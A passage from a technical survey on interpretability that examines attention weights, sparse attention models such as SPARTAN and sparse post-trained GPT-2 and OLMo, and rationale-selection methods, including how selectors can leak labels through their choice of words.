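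They also trained a second LSTM on IMDb to be accurate while making its attention weights as different as possible from those of the first. The difference reached 0.67 out of a possible 0.69, and accuracy was still 90%. When they instead kept the first network's parameters and changed only the attention weights, accuracy fell to 76%. The labels therefore don't determine which positions must receive weight, because the encoder can learn to move information between positions to suit very different attention weights.

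### Does sparsity make attention a better guide to the input?

If attention weights show which words matter, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. Meister and colleagues compared them with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the prediction changes when one word is removed. The leave-one-out score is close to the definition of a dependency, except when either of two words is enough for the prediction.

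On IMDb, agreement fell as they increased λ in sparsegen. They found this surprising and concluded that sparsity may make attention less useful for explanation. But across their full results, replacing softmax with sparsemax lowered agreement in seven of twelve comparisons and raised it in five. The largest fall was from 0.67 to 0.44, for the transformer on IMDb with gradients, and the largest rise was from 0.25 to 0.45, for the LSTM on SST.

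The choice of measure may also account for some of the fall. Kendall's τ-b, the rank correlation they used, cannot reach 1 when one ranking has many ties and the other has none. Sparse attention produces many ties at zero, while gradients almost never tie. If 10 of 200 words had positive weights, and these were the ten most important words in the right order, the score would still be only 0.31.

Agreement with the importance of the hidden states was much better. For the LSTMs, it rose from 0.49–0.80 with softmax to 0.97–0.99 with sparsemax. Such high agreement is nearly automatic, since a hidden state with zero weight can't contribute to the sum. Sparse attention identifies which hidden states the final layers use, but not which words the model uses.

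Another result is unusable as published. Meister and colleagues report correlations of −0.41 to −0.94 between λ and the entropy of the words' influence on the prediction. They define λ so that a larger value means sparser attention, so the negative correlations would mean that influence becomes more concentrated as attention becomes sparser. They conclude the opposite, and the appendix doesn't resolve the conflict.

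Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, had reached a more favourable conclusion. They treat explanation as communication. An explainer picks a few words from the text to convey a classifier's prediction, and a simple model called the layperson guesses the prediction from those words alone. The score is the share of guesses that match the classifier. Across text classification and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), explainers based on attention did better than those based on gradients or erasure. Sparse attention was also simpler than training a network to select words at random and rewarding good selections. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 86.3% on SST with sparsemax and 86.2% with softmax.

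The two studies don't really contradict each other, because they measure different things. A layperson trained on the selected words can use any word that helps predict the classifier's output. Suppose a biography classifier predicts "nurse" because of the word "patient", but the explainer passes on "she". The layperson can learn that "she" usually goes with "nurse" and guess correctly. A high score therefore shows that the selected words are enough to infer the prediction, but they may be proxies for the words the classifier used.

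Treviso and Martins argue that building the explainer into the classifier favours faithfulness, since the attention weights also influence the decision. This argument holds for hidden states, but their explanations are lists of words.

### A test on time series with known causes

The true causes in simulated time series are known, so researchers can compare attention weights with them directly. Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, trained ordinary transformers to predict the next values of several variables from their past values. Attention weights contained little information about which past values caused which later ones in deep transformers, but were much more accurate in one-layer transformers. We would expect this pattern if attention weights stop corresponding to individual inputs once earlier layers have mixed those inputs together.

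The deep transformers had nevertheless learned much of the causal structure. Wang and colleagues used no sparsity penalty during training. They recovered the structure from gradients by keeping the inputs with the largest average influence on each variable. Their F1 score, which combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that are true, averaged 0.62 across all simulations. The best established method scored 0.37, and random guessing scored 0.04. Researchers can therefore find dependencies without sparse training, and in deep networks a good measure of influence may matter more than the attention formula.

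The supporting theorem requires that no hidden variable create false associations between the inputs and the target, and that all causes act with a delay. The transformer produced spurious links when the data omitted some of the variables. A regression likewise produces a spurious link, to the proxy x₃, when x₁ is missing from the data.

Mahesh, Vashisht and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Transformers with Sparse Attention for Granger Causality*, use sparse attention that keeps the ten most heavily weighted of twenty past time steps. To identify links, they mask one variable at a time in the trained network and measure how much the prediction errors grow, rather than relying on the attention weights. On 80 small linear simulations, the method ranked true links above false ones 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 47% to 67% for a classical regression test.

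### SPARTAN: counting every route

A zero attention weight shows that an input has no effect on an output only if the inputs start out separate and there is a way to track where their information goes. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) built a transformer that meets both conditions. It predicts the next state of each object in a scene from the current states of all the objects, each of which enters as its own vector.

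For every pair of objects, each layer computes the probability that a gate is open:

P(Aᵢⱼ = 1) = σ(qᵢ · kⱼ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the vectors qᵢ and kⱼ come from the current states of objects i and j. The network then draws Aᵢⱼ as 1 or 0. If Aᵢⱼ is 0, the layer doesn't add object j's content to object i. The gates depend on the current state, so the gate between a ball and a paddle can be open when they collide and closed otherwise.

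Closing the direct gate in every layer still leaves indirect routes. Lei and colleagues count all of them with a path matrix:

Ā = (Aᴸ + I) … (A² + I)(A¹ + I)

The superscripts number the L layers, and I is the identity matrix, which represents each object passing its own state on to the next layer. With two layers, the product expands to

A²A¹ + A² + A¹ + I

The term A²A¹ counts the two-step routes. If object 3 has an open gate to object 2 in the first layer, and object 2 has one to object 1 in the second, then Ā₁₃ is 1 even if A¹₁₃ and A²₁₃ are both 0. A zero in Ā means no route of any length leads from one object to the other.

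Training minimises the expected number of routes, subject to a ceiling on the prediction loss:

minimise E|Ā| subject to loss ≤ τ

Lei and colleagues set τ to the loss of a fully connected model. In practice they minimise E|Ā| + λ(loss − τ) and adjust λ automatically, raising it while the loss is above τ and lowering it when the loss is below. The network first learns to predict, then starts to lose routes.

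This penalty is closer to L0 than to L1, because an open gate adds the same amount to the penalty however much information passes through it. It therefore avoids the shrinkage that leads the lasso to select x₃.

The published formula leaves one small gap because it computes the softmax denominator over all objects and applies the gates only to the numerator. Closing object j's gate blocks its content, but a change in j can still alter the denominator and so rescale what the open gates let through.

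### Is the sparsest accurate model the causal one?

Lei and colleagues defend the method with a simple case in which one object affects another and many others are irrelevant. A model with ordinary attention can predict well while giving weight to every object, and the true cause may not get the most weight. With hard gates and a sparsity penalty, each irrelevant route raises the objective, and leaving out the true cause raises the prediction error, so the best model should contain only the causal route.

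This works when the cause has no good substitute. If two objects always carry the same information, a route from either one gives the same loss and the same count. The argument also depends on how tight the loss ceiling is. For a given λ, closing a route in a particular state improves the objective if it raises the loss there by less than 1/λ. Routes with weak effects therefore close first, and as the three-variable example showed, a single proxy can replace two true causes when the ceiling allows enough error. A fully connected model's loss isn't necessarily the lowest possible. If a sparser model can predict better, it can lose true routes without exceeding the ceiling.

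Several features of the experiments reduce the risk from proxies. One test environment is a version of the video game Pong, with a ball, a score and two paddles that follow the ball. Masks supplied with the data separate the objects, so their states aren't mixed at the start. The image of the ball shows its position at two consecutive moments, which gives its velocity. Without this information, a paddle's movement might be a clue to where the ball was heading.

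The training data also come from altered environments. In the normal game both paddles follow the ball, so the left paddle's position is a reasonable proxy for the ball's height when predicting the right paddle. In one altered environment the left paddle moves away from the ball, which reverses this relation. A model that relied on the proxy would need a different rule for the right paddle there, and switching rules requires a route from a vector identifying the environment. The penalty counts that route too. A model that uses the ball can keep the same rule for the right paddle, so it doesn't need the extra route.

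Lei and colleagues don't prove that their method recovers the true local graph, and they list this as a limitation.

### Graph recovery, robustness and a failed re-implementation

The main measure of success is again the number of missed and spurious connections. The table compares SPARTAN with an ordinary transformer and with a model that learns one graph for all moments. CREATE is a physics simulation with balls, ladders, walls and cannons, and the traffic data are recordings of real vehicles.

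| Method | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Transformer with a threshold on attention | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| One fixed graph | 5.42 | 8.77 | – |

SPARTAN also predicted about as accurately as the ordinary transformer, or slightly better. The comparison gives the transformer an advantage, because Lei and colleagues chose its threshold using the true graphs. The traffic column is weaker evidence than the others because it measures agreement with people's labels of which vehicles seemed relevant to the driver. Lei and colleagues describe these labels as subjective.

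The SPARTAN paper also measured how much the prediction error changed when objects with no causal effect on the predicted object were removed. This intervention tests whether the network itself depends on those objects. SPARTAN's error changed much less than the ordinary transformer's. In traffic, the error changed by 25% to 38% for other published models, by 22% for a model trained specifically to resist such removals, and by less than 22% for SPARTAN. Even with perfect gates, the error should change somewhat, because removing an object removes its term from the softmax denominator.

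Petri, Asprino and Gangemi (2025) had less success reproducing the graph result. In *Learning Local Causal World Models with State Space Models and Attention*, they re-implemented the method for Pong because the original code was not public. They applied the same kind of penalty to a transformer and to a state space model. The state space model first predicts how each object would move by itself, then adds interactions through attention.

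| Network | Penalty | Prediction error (× 10⁻⁴) | Graph distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Yes | 5.27 | 11.15 |
| Transformer | No | 5.34 | 16.81 |
| State space model | Yes | 2.90 | 1.41 |
| State space model | No | 3.46 | 16.40 |

Petri and colleagues report a distance of 11.15 for their sparse transformer, more than seven times the 1.51 that Lei and colleagues report, and attribute the gap to differences in implementation. One possible cause is the gate, since Petri and colleagues' formula uses the sigmoid value itself and doesn't mention drawing a 0 or 1. But the state space model had the same gates and recovered the graph very well.

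The penalty helped both networks, which otherwise connected every pair of objects. But the sparse transformer predicted as well as the dense one even though its graph was mostly wrong. A network trained with a sparsity penalty can therefore have low error and still keep the wrong connections. Which connections remain also depends on the architecture and the details of training, and real data usually has no known true graph to check them against.

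### When sparsity picks out the right hidden quantities

In *Disentangling Dynamical Systems*, Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues (2026) have since developed some theory for the method on a related problem. They consider systems whose behaviour depends on unobserved parameters, such as masses or spring stiffness. A network computes its own set of parameters from a recorded trajectory and passes them to a SPARTAN model, which has to reproduce the trajectory from its starting state. They study when the learned parameters correspond one to one with the true ones.

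Suppose that θ₁ affects only x₁ and θ₂ affects only x₂. Instead of learning θ₁ and θ₂ separately, the network could learn the mixtures ½(θ₁ + θ₂) and ½(θ₁ − θ₂), which contain the same information. Each of x₁ and x₂ would then depend on both mixtures, which takes four connections instead of two. A penalty on connections therefore favours the separate parameters. Such a penalty can help determine the coordinates, whereas the lasso uses coordinates fixed in advance.

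Their theorem covers models that reproduce the trajectories exactly and use no more connections than the true system. Under some further conditions, the learned parameters match the true ones, up to their order and a smooth change of scale for each, if every parameter i satisfies

∩ Pa(a) = {i}, taken over every variable a that parameter i affects

where Pa(a) is the set of parameters that affect variable a. In words, no other parameter may affect everything that parameter i affects.

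Otherwise, sparsity can fail to distinguish the true system from a model that mixes its variables. Suppose θ₁ affects only x₁, and θ₂ affects both x₁ and x₂. A model could replace θ₁ with θ₁ + θ₂ and still need only three connections, the same number as the true system.

The condition is easier to satisfy when connections change with the state. For example, a ball's mass matters only when the ball collides, and different collisions involve different balls. Another parameter violates the condition only if it appears with parameter i in every local graph that includes i.

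Baumgartner and colleagues tested this on four simulated systems, with eight training runs for each method. In two systems, a single fixed graph satisfies the condition, and both SPARTAN and a sparse model with a fixed graph recovered the parameters almost perfectly. In the other two, only the changing graphs satisfy it, and SPARTAN did well but the fixed-graph model did not. An ordinary transformer also did well on one of these two, a simulation of colliding balls, so the penalty isn't always necessary.

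They also changed the learned parameters by hand. In a system with two particles and one spring, adjusting one learned parameter weakened the spring and altered the path of the particle attached to it, but did not affect the other particle. In a dense model, changing one parameter affected everything.

The theorem does not cover trained models, because every trained model is only approximately accurate. It also assumes that someone knows how many parameters the system has.

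### Making a language model's attention sparse

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) applied the gates to language models in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They started with a trained model, added a gate to every attention link, and continued training on ordinary text. They trained it to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a ceiling, and included an additional term to keep its predictions close to those of the original model.

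| Model | Original loss | Ceiling | Attention links left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B (7 billion parameters) | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the ceilings. A 64-token text, the length used for GPT-2, allows 2,080 links in each attention head, so 0.22% is about five links. At the higher ceilings, the typical probability of the correct next token is about 2% lower for GPT-2 and 4% lower for OLMo. The sparse OLMo performed about as well as the original on standard benchmarks. In a preliminary experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model showed no drop in performance on two tests of retrieving a fact from a long text.

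These declines in performance are small for such a large reduction, but an average over ordinary text is a poor measure of rare skills. If a link matters for one sentence in ten thousand, removing it hardly affects the average, but keeping it can also add little to the sparsity penalty, because the gates can stay closed for the other sentences. Benchmarks test only some of these skills.

Draye and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that matter for particular tasks. They replaced the activation of one component at a time with its value on an altered prompt and ranked components by the effect on the answer. They then froze all but the top-ranked components, keeping enough of them to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task that requires copying a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads and the sparse version needed nine.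 On the other tasks they tried, such as continuing a sentence with the right name, the sparse versions of GPT-2 and OLMo needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

Ranking heads by their individual effects may exaggerate the difference. In the original GPT-2, backup heads can hide the effect of an important head, so the method would rank it low and include many other heads first. Whatever the reason, the sparse circuits are still far easier to examine, which helps anyone who intends to use the sparse model.

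A link in such a circuit connects positions, though, and the hidden state at a position can still mix several words. Unlike Lei and colleagues, Draye and colleagues penalise the number of open gates in each layer, not the number of routes through all the layers. In their example prompt, "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model account for most of the connection between "large" and the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. All five take information from the position of "large", but whether they do so depends partly on features that represent "opposite". A list of the positions they read from would therefore leave out a word that the answer depends on.

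### Does the sparse model still compute as the original did?

The sparse GPT-2 model mostly doesn't use the same heads and links as the original. Draye and colleagues compared the two models' highest-ranked heads on two tasks and found that about 40% to 50% were the same. They also compared the open links of each sparse head with an equal number of the strongest links in the corresponding original head. Only 5% to 10% matched, compared with 2% to 5% for heads paired at random.

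In the original GPT-2, many heads in the later layers give a large share of their attention to the marker at the start of a text. In the sparse model, that share falls sharply after the first three layers and is about zero from the sixth layer on.

These differences affect what we can conclude from the small number of links. Draye and colleagues suggest that much of the computation in attention is redundant, and Barez and colleagues say that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. The experiment shows that a model can learn to do without most of its links, but not that the original model made no use of them. GPT-2 was trained for a further 1.2 million steps with all its parameters free to change, so other parts could take over what the lost links had done. Draye and colleagues also note that keeping only the strongest few links of an already trained model, with no further training,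 breaks its performance, so the weaker links were contributing something, at least collectively.

They don't regard the reorganisation as a failure, because they want a model that is easier to understand, not a description of the original. If a developer replaces the original with the sparse model, the circuits describe the system in use. An auditor who has to explain the original can use the circuits only as suggestions about where to look, and would need to test each one by intervening on the original model.

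## Rationales selected by a sparse mask

A zero attention weight often fails to exclude a word because earlier layers have already combined information from different words. Rationale systems avoid this by having a selector remove words before the predictor receives the text. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced this design for text. The selector learns which words to pass on from how well the predictor performs with them, without labels marking the right words.

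### The selector, the predictor and the penalty

For each word t, the selector computes a probability and then draws mₜ, which is 1 if the word stays and 0 if it goes. Training minimises the average of

(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σₜ mₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |mₜ − mₜ₋₁|

where y is the true score and ŷ is the prediction from the selected words. The second term counts the selected words. The third counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, so it favours phrases over scattered words. In their main experiment, Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to 2λ₁. Ten consecutive words in the middle of a text then add 14λ₁ to the objective, and ten isolated words add 50λ₁.

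The mask contains only zeros and ones, so the sum of its entries equals the number of nonzero entries, and the L1 and L0 penalties are the same. The mask therefore avoids the lasso's shrinkage but can still select a proxy when the budget is too small. The selection differs from text to text and the predictor changes with it, so the lasso theorems don't apply and the irrepresentable condition is at most an analogy.

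A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient, so Lei and colleagues sample a few masks for each text and shift probability towards those with a lower total loss. Many later systems replace this sampling with a smooth approximation during training.

Unlike attention, this design guarantees that changing an unselected word cannot change the prediction, as long as the mask stays the same. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation*, take this to settle faithfulness, so that researchers can concentrate on whether rationales make sense to people. But the selector reads the whole text, so changing an unselected word may change the mask. For example, a selector could identify nurses by the word "patient", then pass on a comma for nurses and a full stop for professors. The predictor could learn this code and classify everyone correctly. The whole system would then depend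 on "patient", although the word never appears in a rationale.

### Proxies already in the data

Lei and colleagues tested their system on 1.58 million beer reviews. Each reviewer also rated the beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste, and gave an overall score. The ratings correlate at 0.635 on average, and they warn that training directly on such data can confuse the model. For each aspect, they predicted the rating from the other four and kept the 80,000 to 90,000 reviews with the largest errors, where the correlations are much weaker. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall score stayed above 0.5.

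On these selected reviews, the system kept 7% to 14% of the words. Of the words it kept, 96% came from sentences about the right aspect for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate. A comparable attention model scored 81%, 88% and 65%.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, explain what can go wrong on the full data. Training both networks for accuracy approximately maximises the mutual information between the label Y and the rationale Z,

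I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(Y | Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale. This quantity measures how well the rationale predicts the label, whatever the reason for the association.

Their example has three comments, each either positive or negative. The smell score depends on the smell comment and matches it 90% of the time. The overall comment depends on the smell score and matches it 90% of the time. The palate comment copies the other two when they agree and is otherwise positive or negative with equal probability. Each comment predicts the smell score with 90% accuracy and contains 0.53 bits of information about it, so a selector that may keep only one gains nothing by choosing the smell comment over the others.

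In the earlier regression example, allowing a second variable removed the proxy x₃, but here it removes only one of the two proxies. The best pair is the smell comment and the overall verdict, which together contain 0.74 bits about the score, compared with 0.61 for the palate comment paired with either of the others. The verdict stays because it is an effect of the score and contains information about the score that the smell comment, its cause, lacks. Swapping the smell comment and the verdict would leave every probability in the example unchanged, so these records cannot show which is the cause and which is the effect.

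If the selector chooses the palate comment, the predictor depends on it. Chang and colleagues accept that such a rationale may be faithful to the model's behaviour even though it doesn't explain the reviewer's score, and they aim to change what the model uses.

### Comparing environments

Their correction requires data from at least two environments, such as reviews of different brands. It adds the condition that, once the rationale is known, the environment gives no further information about the label. Suppose that smell comments are positive 50% of the time in the first environment and 60% in the second. When the smell comment is positive, the score is still positive with probability 90%. But when the verdict is positive, the score is now positive with probability 92.6%, and when the verdict is negative, the score is negative with probability 86.7%. Of the three, only the smell comment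 satisfies the condition.

The method, invariant rationalization, uses two predictors. Both take the rationale as input, and one also takes the identity of the environment. If the rationale has the same relation to the label in every environment, knowing the environment doesn't improve the prediction. The selector therefore minimises the loss of the predictor that sees only the rationale, plus a penalty on the gap between the two predictors' losses.

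Chang and colleagues first tested invariant rationalization with a proxy they planted. They added a comma or a full stop to the start of the sentences in film reviews, so that the mark matched the review's sentiment 90% of the time in one half of the training data and 70% in the other. In the test data, it matched 10% or 30% of the time. The standard method included the planted mark in 78% of its test rationales and classified 72% of the reviews correctly. Invariant rationalization never included the mark and classified 87% correctly.

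They then trained on 10,000 of the beer reviews with the most strongly correlated ratings. The table gives results for rationales of 20 words. F1 here measures how well the selected words match the words people marked as relevant.

| Aspect | Standard, accuracy | Standard, F1 | Invariant, accuracy | Invariant, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 77.7 | 12.3 | 81.3 | 53.5 |
| Aroma | 78.9 | 34.3 | 81.9 | 42.6 |
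| Palate | 77.1 | 21.6 | 80.5 | 48.0 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to which aspect the system has found. With ten-word rationales for appearance, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy, 75.2% and 75.7%, but people had marked only 13.5% of the words the first method selected, compared with 49.5% for the second.

Suitable environments are hard to find. Chang and colleagues divided the reviews by how well the ratings of the other aspects predicted the target rating, which required extra labels for the proxies they wanted to exclude. Liu and colleagues object that dividing a dataset this way takes prior knowledge of the non-causal features, and they cite theoretical work on how hard it is to find a division that exposes them all. The mask can also still select a proxy if its relation to the label is the same in every environment. The altered versions of Pong used to train SPARTAN worked for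 the same reason as these environments, but there the researchers could create whatever changes they needed.

### What the unselected words still reveal

Liu and colleagues propose a criterion that needs no environments. They assume that in the beer reviews, a good brand makes both the smell and the taste likely to be good, and only the comment on smell determines the smell score. With 90% agreement at each step, a positive taste comment implies a positive smell score with probability 75.6%, compared with 90% for a positive smell comment. A selector that compared the two would choose smell, but this comparison may never happen in joint training. Once the predictor has learned to use taste comments, giving it smell words that it hasn't yet learned to use increases the error, so the selector keeps choosing taste.

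Liu and colleagues require that the unselected text contain no further information about the label once the selected text is known. They derive this criterion from d-separation, a rule for determining independence from a causal diagram. A third variable d-separates two others if it blocks every path between them. The path from the taste comment to the smell score runs through the brand and the smell comment, so selecting the smell comment blocks it. Selecting the taste comment leaves the direct path from the smell comment to the score open. Liu and colleagues prove that, if the label has no effect on the text, a selection contains all the label's direct causes exactly when it d-separates the label from everything else. Selecting the whole text trivially meets this condition, so the method still needs a length penalty.

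The assumption about the label fails in Chang and colleagues' example, where the score influences the overall verdict, and in the occupation biographies, where the person has the job before the biography is written. For the beer reviews, Liu and colleagues write that annotators assign the score after reading the comments, but according to Lei and colleagues, the reviewers gave the ratings themselves. If so, the comment and the score both come from drinking the beer, and the text may contain no cause of the score.

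There is a further problem with the claim that this is a new criterion. In practice, the selector minimises a divergence between two predictions, one from the full text X and one from the rationale Z. If both predictions are exact, the average divergence is

H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X)

The second term doesn't depend on the selection, so minimising the divergence is the same as minimising H(Y | Z), or maximising mutual information. The two criteria have identical best solutions, and any improvement must come from how training reaches them. One likely reason is that the predictor now also trains on full texts. It learns to use smell words whether or not the selector passes them on, which removes the trap described above.

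*Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, does change the maximum mutual information (MMI) criterion. The selector now maximises the divergence between the prediction from the full text and the prediction from the text *without* the rationale. The average divergence measures how much information about the label the text loses when the rationale is removed. The table applies both measures to the example with taste, smell and brand.

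| Selected comment | Information it contains about the smell score | Information lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.53 bits | 0.33 bits |
| Taste | 0.20 bits | 0 |
| Something irrelevant | 0 | 0 |

Under the old criterion, the taste comment is better than an irrelevant one, so a selector that starts with irrelevant words may move to taste. The two are equally bad under the new criterion, and only the smell comment is better.

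They also use this argument against adding a penalty for spurious features to the old criterion, as invariant rationalization does. Suppose the loss is 0.3 for the true cause, 0.4 for a proxy and 0.7 for noise, and a penalty adds λ to the proxy's loss. At λ = 0.1, the proxy is still better than noise and can attract the selector. At λ = 1, noise is better than the proxy, so a selector that starts with the proxy may move to noise. The two are equal only at λ = 0.3, and the right value would differ between proxies. A penalty that is too strong seems the lesser problem in this example, since only the true cause improves on noise. But Liu and colleagues point out that each extra move gives training another chance to get stuck.

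Like other removal tests, the new criterion can underrate a rationale when the remaining text carries similar information. If a reviewer praises the smell twice and the rationale covers only one passage, removing that passage loses little information. A strong proxy in the remaining text has a similar effect. In Chang and colleagues' example, removing the palate comment loses nothing, as it should, but removing the smell comment loses 0.13 bits, the same as removing the overall verdict, so the criterion can't separate cause from effect there either.

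### How much do the corrections help?

The next table gives F1 scores on the correlated beer reviews for rationales containing about 10% of the words. The first row comes from earlier work, as reprinted in the 2023 paper on d-separation. The second row comes from a rerun of the standard method in the 2024 paper.

| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, copied scores | 23.6 | 37.6 | 24.0 |
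| Standard, run again | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 |
| Invariant rationalization, copied scores | 36.2 | 40.1 | 39.5 |
| D-separation | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 |
| Information lost by removal | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 |

The difference between the first two rows is larger than most differences between methods. When rerun, the standard method beats the copied scores for invariant rationalization on every aspect, and d-separation improves on the rerun by only 0.7 points for palate. Chang and colleagues found a clear benefit in their own comparison under equal conditions, so the copied scores don't refute their result. But the scores do show that implementation details can matter more than the criterion.

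The aroma result for the standard method averages five training runs, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Some runs must have found the right words while others missed them almost completely. We would expect this variation if several selections predict well and the starting point determines which one training reaches. The newest criterion has the best scores in the table, with standard deviations below 2 points, so it may help mainly by making bad runs rarer.

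### Masks that signal the label

All of these proxies were already in the data, but a selector can also create a new correlation. The lasso keeps one set of variables for the whole dataset, so its selection contains no information about any particular example. A mask varies from text to text, so its choice of words can itself carry information about each text.

Choosing one of 100 positions can carry log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. This is enough to encode the label, since telling positive from negative takes one bit and naming one of the 28 occupations in the biographies takes 4.8. A free choice of ten words out of 100 can carry 44 bits. Requiring the ten to be consecutive reduces this to 6.5 bits, which is still more than enough for either task. Some systems delete unselected words and close the gaps, which hides the positions, but the selector's choice of words can still encode the label, as with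 the comma and the full stop.

A sparsity penalty encourages such codes because a code needs only one word, while a rationale that gives the real evidence may need several. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues prove this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) for labels that the input fully determines. If there are at least as many input features as classes, and the penalty rises with the number of selected features, then the best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor never selects more than one feature per example.

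L2X, a 2018 method, trains a selector and a predictor together under a fixed limit on the number of features. On images of handwritten digits, it reached 96.0% accuracy while passing the predictor only one of the 784 pixels. The selector recognised the digit and conveyed it to the predictor through the position of the pixel it chose.

Their test for this problem, EVAL-X, trains a separate predictor on randomly masked images. A coin flip decides whether each pixel stays, so the masks contain no information about the digit and the predictor has to learn from the visible pixels. The investigator then gives it the pixels the selector chose. Some earlier evaluations trained a new predictor on the selector's own masks, which does not work as a test because that predictor could learn the same code.

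REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed as a replacement for L2X, uses the same idea during training. Its predictor learns only from random masks, and its selector has to find a small set of pixels that this predictor can use. To check that the benefit came from the random masks, they also built BASE-X, which resembles REAL-X but trains its predictor on the selector's masks. INVASE, like L2X, is an earlier method that trains the selector and predictor jointly.

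| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's 11.4% accuracy is about what guessing among ten digits would give. BASE-X signalled certain 1s and 7s by selecting a few pixels or none.

When the task was to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, the three jointly trained methods fell to between 51% and 54% under EVAL-X, where guessing would give about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29.

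The same thing happens with text. Liu and colleagues (2023) initialised the selector with masks that already leaked the label, to three degrees, and trained on palate reviews with weak correlations between aspects. As the initial leak grew, the standard method's F1 fell from 42.7 to 10.8 and then 8.8, while its accuracy rose from 83.9% to 87.6%. The F1 of their own method stayed between 61 and 63, probably because its predictor also has to process full texts and so can't rely only on the label leaked by the mask.

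More powerful networks may make the problem worse. On appearance reviews, the standard method's F1 fell from 72.3 with small recurrent networks to 14.7 with BERT, a larger pretrained language model. The F1 of Liu and colleagues' method rose from 80.1 to 87.1 with the same change. Liu and colleagues suspect overfitting but describe the obstacles as mysterious, and report that results with pretrained models depend heavily on small tuning choices.

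### Dependencies that a rationale leaves out

A mask can also encode part of the computation instead of the whole answer. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart damage, is abnormal, heart imaging best predicts the risk of death. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can use the troponin value to choose the appropriate image and pass on only that image. The predictor then applies the rule that matches the type of image it receives, so troponin never appears in a rationale, although it affects every patient's prediction.

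Jethani and colleagues prove that the best solution for a jointly trained system omits variables that serve only to choose between rules, provided that each rule uses a different set of inputs. In simulations with one such variable, REAL-X selected it every time, while the jointly trained methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. But REAL-X made more false selections in some settings. In one simulation, 10.7% of its selected features were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE and BASE-X.

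### What should replace the missing parts?

Random masks solve the problem only if the predictor learns to handle missing parts correctly. If each of 784 pixels is kept with probability one half, about 392 remain, with a standard deviation of 14. EVAL-X is therefore almost never trained on an image with just one pixel, so its score for L2X is an extrapolation. The conclusion about L2X is surely right, since the brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits 96% of the time. For less extreme selections, a low EVAL-X score could partly reflect masks unlike those in its training.

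Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, examine what should replace the unselected parts of an input. They show that Lei and colleagues' system, L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all fit the same statistical model, with different choices for the selector, the penalty and the replacement values. The experiments with L2X, INVASE and REAL-X used zero as the replacement, so the predictor may not distinguish a hidden pixel from a black one. Jethani and colleagues recommend a value that never occurs in the data. But when Senetaire and colleagues varied the value in a simulation, selections became much worse outside the range from −1 to 1, even though the inputs had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.

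One remedy is to fill the gaps left by the mask with several random but plausible values and average the predictions. This makes it harder for the choice of parts to encode the label, because the predictor can't easily tell the selected parts from the filled-in ones. In one test, each image showed a handwritten digit beside a garment, in random order, and the label was the digit, so any selected pixel on the garment's side was an error. When the methods selected about 10% of the pixels, random filling produced fewer such errors than filling with zeros, with or without REAL-X's separate training of the predictor. Random filling needs a reasonable model of what could fill each gap, which is harder to find for complex data.

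### Codes that start by chance

In most of these experiments, training rewards the selector for signaling the label. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a spurious code can begin without that reward. They trained a selector on reviews of beer aroma with no objective except to keep about 10% of the words, so training did not favor informative words. A predictor trained on these selections still reached about 95% accuracy on the training data, while a predictor trained on full texts scored only about 58% when given the same words. They conclude that the selected words contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to treat meaningless patterns as signs of the label.

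That predictor did poorly on validation data, which suggests a simpler explanation for the 95%. A large network can use chance correlations in a finite sample to memorise which fragments went with which label in training. If the selector ignores the label, it creates no correlation that would persist in new data. The 58% may also underestimate the information in the fragments, because a predictor trained on full reviews was not trained on a scattered tenth of one.

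The experiment still shows how a code could arise. Suppose the predictor learns by chance that a full stop means "positive". In joint training, the selector then reduces the error by passing on full stops from positive reviews and something else from negative ones. This creates a real correlation between selected full stops and positive reviews, which can persist in new data because the selector can detect sentiment there too. In one example, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge choosing for effect, the standard system correctly classified a review as positive about a beer's appearance with a single full stop as its rationale.

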